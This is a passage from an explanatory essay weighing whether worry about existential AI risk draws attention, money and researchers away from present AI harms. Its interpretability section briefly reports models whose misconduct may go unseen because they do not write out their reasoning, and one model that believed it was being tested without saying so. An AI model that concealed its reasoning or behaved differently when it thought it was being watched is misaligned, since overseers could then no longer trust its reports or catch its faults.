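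Most of the estimated effects could not be distinguished from zero. For each standard deviation increase in interest in existential risk, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 standard deviations. Searches for copyright fell by 0.3 (95 per cent interval −0.44 to −0.10), and searches for "AI ethics" fell by 0.1 (−0.24 to −0.02). Both intervals exclude zero, and both declines support the critics, although people search for copyright for many reasons unconnected with AI.

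The model works only if no other cause affects both kinds of search, and Grunewald admitted that this was probably false. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, just before the wave of warnings about extinction, and a new product could easily have changed what people searched for. Another reason not to trust the smaller estimates is that the model implied that interest in existential risk slightly reduced searches for Paul Christiano, one of the people best known for working on it.

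Grunewald also looked at grants to organisations that work on present harms. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three, an increase from about $114,000 to $443,000 a year. Its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. The MacArthur Foundation also made new grants in 2023, and that November ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

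These figures rule out a sudden collapse in funding, but they don't show whether the grants would have been larger without the alarm about extinction. Foundations may have begun considering some of the grants before the alarm started. Alexander separately argued that money for long-term risk would not otherwise go to present harms, because the funders have different aims.

News coverage might matter more than searches, because researchers have long regarded the media as agenda setters (*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, 2025). The critics' case looks weaker here. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared news articles with academic papers on AI risk and found that journalists put more emphasis on tangible harms to society. Misuse of AI ranked second among the risks in the news and third in the papers. Misinformation was also more prominent in the news than in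 the papers, where it ranked seventh. Journalists may have written less about present harms than they would have without warnings of extinction, but they did not abandon the subject.

### What governments pay attention to

Officials could be distracted even if the public is not. Freire, Nahon and colleagues call the distraction question contested for this reason in their September 2026 review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*. They accept that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against distraction in individuals, but think it leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

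Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, argue that worry about speculative risks has already distracted policymakers from present harms. They reviewed 167 papers and sorted the dangers described into 14 categories, including discrimination, privacy violations and the exploitation of workers and natural resources. They contrast this research with the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit and the G7's Hiroshima process on AI, which they say concentrated on technical safety and speculative catastrophes. They call the result a "visibility gap".

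The summit is a good example for them because its programme had a fixed number of places. Three of its four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth dealt with democracy, civil rights and fairness. Grunewald counted this as some evidence of crowding out, but thought an international meeting would naturally favour global dangers. The organisers gave a similar reason, saying that national governments and existing international processes were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation.

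Whether worry about catastrophe took attention away from present harms at the summit depends on what Britain would have done without that worry. It might have held the same summit with three roundtables on fairness, or it might have held no summit, and so no roundtables on fairness. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues show that researchers had documented many harms that the summit barely covered, but their literature review can't show which of the two would have happened.

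Politicians continued to address present harms in 2023 and 2024. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues use the veto as evidence that politicians were not preoccupied with the future. The veto is weaker evidence than they suggest, because legislators had already spent time on the bill.

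Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist and prominent critic of AI hype, once believed the distraction argument. When Hoes and Gilardi published their paper in 2025, he wrote that he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought that neither individuals nor the coalitions that lobby governments had been distracted. He wrote that since the Biden order, campaigners for AI safety and AI ethics had often benefited from each other, despite being generally unwilling to work together. This is one observer's judgement, but it carries some weight because he had previously argued the opposite.

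Trippenbach and colleagues describe how the two concerns could come to reinforce each other. Public interest in regulating AI, as measured by Google searches, was close to zero until August 2025, when news spread of a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. Politicians who respond to such a case might require safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, which would also help against more dangerous systems. But they might equally settle for age limits on chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues therefore expect the wider benefit only if campaigners press for the broader rules.

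## Whether the two kinds of work compete for money and people

Towards the end of his second post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander turned from attention to money. He remembered an article whose author wanted funding for research into cures for disabling conditions to be spent on social support instead. This made sense to him because a charity with a disability budget can spend it on either. He thought nobody had a similar budget for AI.

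Alexander's examples of donors to work on long-term AI risk were Elon Musk and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce existential risks. If the fund gave up on AI, he expected it to spend the money on preventing nuclear war, pandemics or another existential risk. He joked that Musk might build a giant tunnel through the moon. He saw no reason for either to start funding research on biased algorithms. Alexander thought Acemoglu might do better with donors who already pay to fight unemployment, since he could ask them to focus on AI instead of another cause of unemployment.

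### What a cut would achieve

The argument depends on the share, s, of the freed money that would reach work on present harms. If a donor cuts $1 million from long-term work and s is 5 per cent, work on present harms gains $50,000. Assuming the other $950,000 does no good, the cut is justified only if $50,000 spent on present harms does more good than $1 million spent on long-term risk. Each dollar spent on present harms would have to do more than 20 times as much good as a dollar spent on long-term risk, or more than 1/s times as much in general.

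In practice, the other $950,000 would probably do some good. If it went to pandemic prevention, and that did half as much good per dollar as the long-term AI work, it would make up for $475,000 of the cut. The $50,000 would then have to make up for the remaining $525,000, so the multiple would fall from 20 to 10.5.

A critic who thinks long-term work is worthless sees no loss in cutting it, and counts it as a gain if any of the money or people move to work on present harms. Alexander compared this with disability activists who find the idea of a cure offensive and so can call for an end to research into cures without giving up anything they value. He thought long-term AI risk sounded enough like science fiction for critics to treat it the same way, and that they were surprised and angry when donors refused to redirect their money.

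Alexander's argument is weaker against what Acemoglu wrote in 2024. If talk of superintelligence works as advertising for AI companies, some long-term work does harm, and cutting it would help even if s were zero.

### Who pays for each kind of work

Recent figures mostly support Alexander's view that the two kinds of work have different donors. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder of work on long-term AI risk. Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, counted $324.3 million in grants from Coefficient Giving's main AI fund in 2025 and $240.6 million for part of 2026. Its public database leaves out some very large grants, including one of $160 million, so the true 2026 total is higher.

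The money for present harms comes from elsewhere. In October 2025, ten American foundations promised $500 million over five years to address AI's effects on work, democracy, education and the arts, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. The donors include the Ford Foundation, known for its work on social justice, and MacArthur, which supports climate and criminal justice reform, as Broadband Breakfast's *Philanthropic Giants Unite on $500 Million Ethical AI Effort* (2025) noted. They have started slowly, with $8 million in first awards from the shared fund and another $10 million set aside for an open call, according to the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026).

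Coefficient Giving's main AI fund therefore gave more than three times as much in 2025 as the ten foundations plan to give in an average year. That gap doesn't show that the larger sum came at the expense of the smaller one, though critics can reasonably object to it. Grunewald had already found that grants to some organisations working on present harms rose in 2023, while alarm about extinction was growing.

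Alexander's guess about where freed money would go looks right for some donors. *SFF 2025 Funding by Cause Area* reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $34 million in 2025, 86 per cent of it to AI and 7 per cent to biosecurity. The guess is less accurate for Coefficient Giving, which gave around $1 billion in total in 2025, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. Much of that pays for global health and farm animal welfare, so money freed from AI might buy malaria nets, which would still do nothing about bail algorithms.

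Some funders support both kinds of work. Groups connected to Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, help fund Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns on both biased algorithms and catastrophic risks. The Omidyar Network is also one of the ten foundations. A donor like this could easily move money from one concern to the other.

The two kinds of work can also compete within a government. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would focus on serious security risks and not on bias. Alexander's argument covers private donors with fixed aims, so it gives little reassurance about a public body with one budget for AI.

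### Choosing a career

Workers have less room than donors to avoid a trade-off. In 2025 the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, named for the rough number of working hours in a career, announced that it would put its active effort into helping people work on the transition to AGI, while keeping its older advice on other problems available. A reader with a new degree in machine learning might care equally about biased hiring software and about losing control of AI, but she can't spend the same hours working on both, even if the two employers have different donors.

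The number of people drawn away from work on present harms depends on what the new AGI researchers would otherwise have done. Suppose the charity persuades 100 people to work on AGI. If 5 of them would have studied algorithmic bias and the other 95 would have gone into finance or biosecurity, the study of algorithmic bias loses only 5 people. The calculation is the same as for money, but s may well be larger for people, because a computer scientist can move between the two fields more easily than a foundation can change its purpose.

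Some jobs are also hard to assign to one side. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Carlsmith (2025) described moving from research on whether transformative AI was close and dangerous to helping design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. He is concerned about much more capable AI, but people already use Claude every day.

### Whether the same research can serve both

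Interpretability was Alexander's main example of research that helps with both concerns. In his first Astral Codex Ten post, he wrote that it could show how parole algorithms reach their decisions now, and later help researchers find out whether an AGI was hiding its real goals.

Researchers now use interpretability to look for hidden reasoning in models already in use. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported on 3 December that Anthropic's team had moved away from trying to understand neural networks completely and towards work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss misconduct. The team also investigates why models have misbehaved. A year earlier, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A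 Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, had described a similar change at Google DeepMind, aimed at making AGI go well.

Parole algorithms have benefited much less. Anyone can read a simple points formula without new science, but defendants often don't have access to it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let a judge consider a risk score at sentencing even though the company behind it kept its weighting secret. A disclosure law would help such a defendant more than anything Anthropic's team is working on.

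The overlap is more promising for language models. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe in writing the numbers inside the original model. A second copy tried to recover the numbers from that description, and training rewarded the pair when the recovered numbers were close to the originals. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The descriptions also included a model's inferences about a user's gender or occupation. An auditor might use them to check whether a hiring assistant was registering an applicant's sex. However, training does not directly reward accurate descriptions, and the researchers had to confirm their findings by other methods.

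The wider literature shows a similar partial overlap. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 on AI safety. Both fields study opaque systems and use methods such as counterfactual explanations, which show what would have to change for a system to decide differently. But most methods for tracing a model's internal mechanisms appear only in safety papers. The fields overlap most directly on the question of whose values a system should follow.

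### Asilomar and the two research communities

Alexander's best evidence of cooperation was the Asilomar conference, which the Future of Life Institute held in California in January 2017. The joint agenda he mentioned was a list of 23 principles, each supported by at least 90 per cent of attendees. One would require any AI system involved in court decisions to give an explanation that a competent person could audit. Others concern sharing the wealth AI creates and planning for existential risks. The list covers both present harms and AI risk, but "agenda" overstates what it was, since the principles committed nobody to any research or spending.

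Few published papers show this cooperation. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed 95.4 per cent of the papers they studied as not engaging with the other field, and only 59 papers as seriously connecting the two. They used a language model to sort the papers and checked part of its work by hand. The 95.4 per cent figure makes the divide look worse than it is, because a paper on a technical fault in a neural network may have no reason to discuss ethics. The results also weakly support Alexander's claim that the long-term side keeps offering alliances. About 1.5 per cent of ethics papers rejected the other field's approach outright, compared with 0.3 per cent of safety papers, and safety papers were somewhat more likely to connect the two.

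Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, sorted 6,442 conference papers by keyword and reported that 83.1 per cent of collaborations between authors stay within safety or within ethics. But they also classed 51 per cent of authors with at least two papers as mixed, meaning their work matched keywords from both fields.

The 83.1 per cent figure appears to leave these mixed authors out. Roytburg and Miller give separate figures of 73.5 per cent for safety researchers and 68.2 per cent for ethics researchers. For every 100 collaborations across the divide, those percentages imply about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics. Together these make 491 of 591 collaborations, or 83.1 per cent, without counting any mixed authors. The figure therefore covers only people who work purely on one side, which excludes about half of the regular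 authors.

The gap between safety and ethics research is modest even among specialists. Roytburg and Miller could link 16.9 per cent of pairings of a safety researcher with an ethics researcher through a chain of at most five collaborations, compared with 21.5 per cent when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels. Many people move between the fields, which makes it easier for research to serve both but also means the fields can compete for the same people.

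### Why some of the work is separate

Alexander wanted the two sides to cooperate, but he also thought it fair for some people to work on superintelligence separately. He began his argument by comparing AI to electricity, which put lamplighters out of work and made it possible to spread propaganda by radio and television. He reasoned that any general-purpose technology makes wrongdoers more efficient, so he saw much of what the op-ed described as the old problem of people misusing tools.

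The comparison understates what AI adds to surveillance. An electric camera still needs a guard to watch the screen, but facial recognition can search millions of faces without one. Alexander acknowledged that narrow AI might need stricter control, as nuclear power did, and said he had no good general answer.

Alexander thought superintelligent AI was different because it would be a new kind of actor, with ethics that people only partly control. Laws against misuse work by deterring or stopping the person using the tool. They offer much less protection if the system itself pursues a harmful goal that nobody chose. Incidents like the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face have made this partly a present harm.

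Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, give a reason not to separate the two kinds of work too sharply. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of an existential risk factor, which makes a catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one. For example, misinformation spread by AI could weaken the response to a deadly pandemic, as false claims about vaccines did during COVID. An arms race between countries could lead developers to skip safety work on a much more capable system.

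Even a modest factor could matter. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at 10% over the next century. If an arms race raised that risk by a tenth, from 10% to 11%, the added percentage point would be ten times the whole risk in the invented example of a 1 in 1,000 catastrophe. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen don't estimate how strong any of these effects are, so they show only that the routes are plausible.

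They challenge Alexander most directly on surveillance. They argue that AI could help a repressive government become permanent, which would count as an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition even if nobody died. Work on the Chinese surveillance system that Alexander compared with electricity might then deserve money from the Long-Term Future Fund. The same argument hardly applies to work on a biased bail formula, which would not obviously lead to such a catastrophe.

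### Joint statements

Campaigners from both sides have often signed the same document. In October 2023 Encode, then called Encode Justice, and the Future of Life Institute called for three American policies to address both present harms and emerging threats. The Elders, a group of former world leaders, issued a joint declaration on weapons of mass destruction, surveillance, discrimination and the environmental costs of data centres. The signers include Kate Crawford and Alondra Nelson, who are known for their work on AI's social effects, and Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, who have warned of extinction.

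In May 2024, Acemoglu signed a statement from Encode alongside Russell, whose warnings the op-ed had told readers to stop worrying about. Revanur, Gandhi and colleagues drew up its demands in *AI 2030*. They want independent audits of AI systems that affect people's rights, public money for research on bias, and a worldwide fund to retrain workers. They also ask governments to direct research towards AI that improves human abilities instead of replacing them, which is close to Acemoglu's remedy.

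Revanur and colleagues make equally specific demands about more capable AI, calling for a global authority that would limit the most dangerous capabilities and track large-scale computing hardware. They don't rank their demands or say which should lose funding if governments can't afford them all, so Acemoglu's and Russell's signatures are little evidence of how either would divide a budget. But Revanur and colleagues do propose bringing both kinds of work together in an international institute, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, to study fairness, alignment and interpretability.
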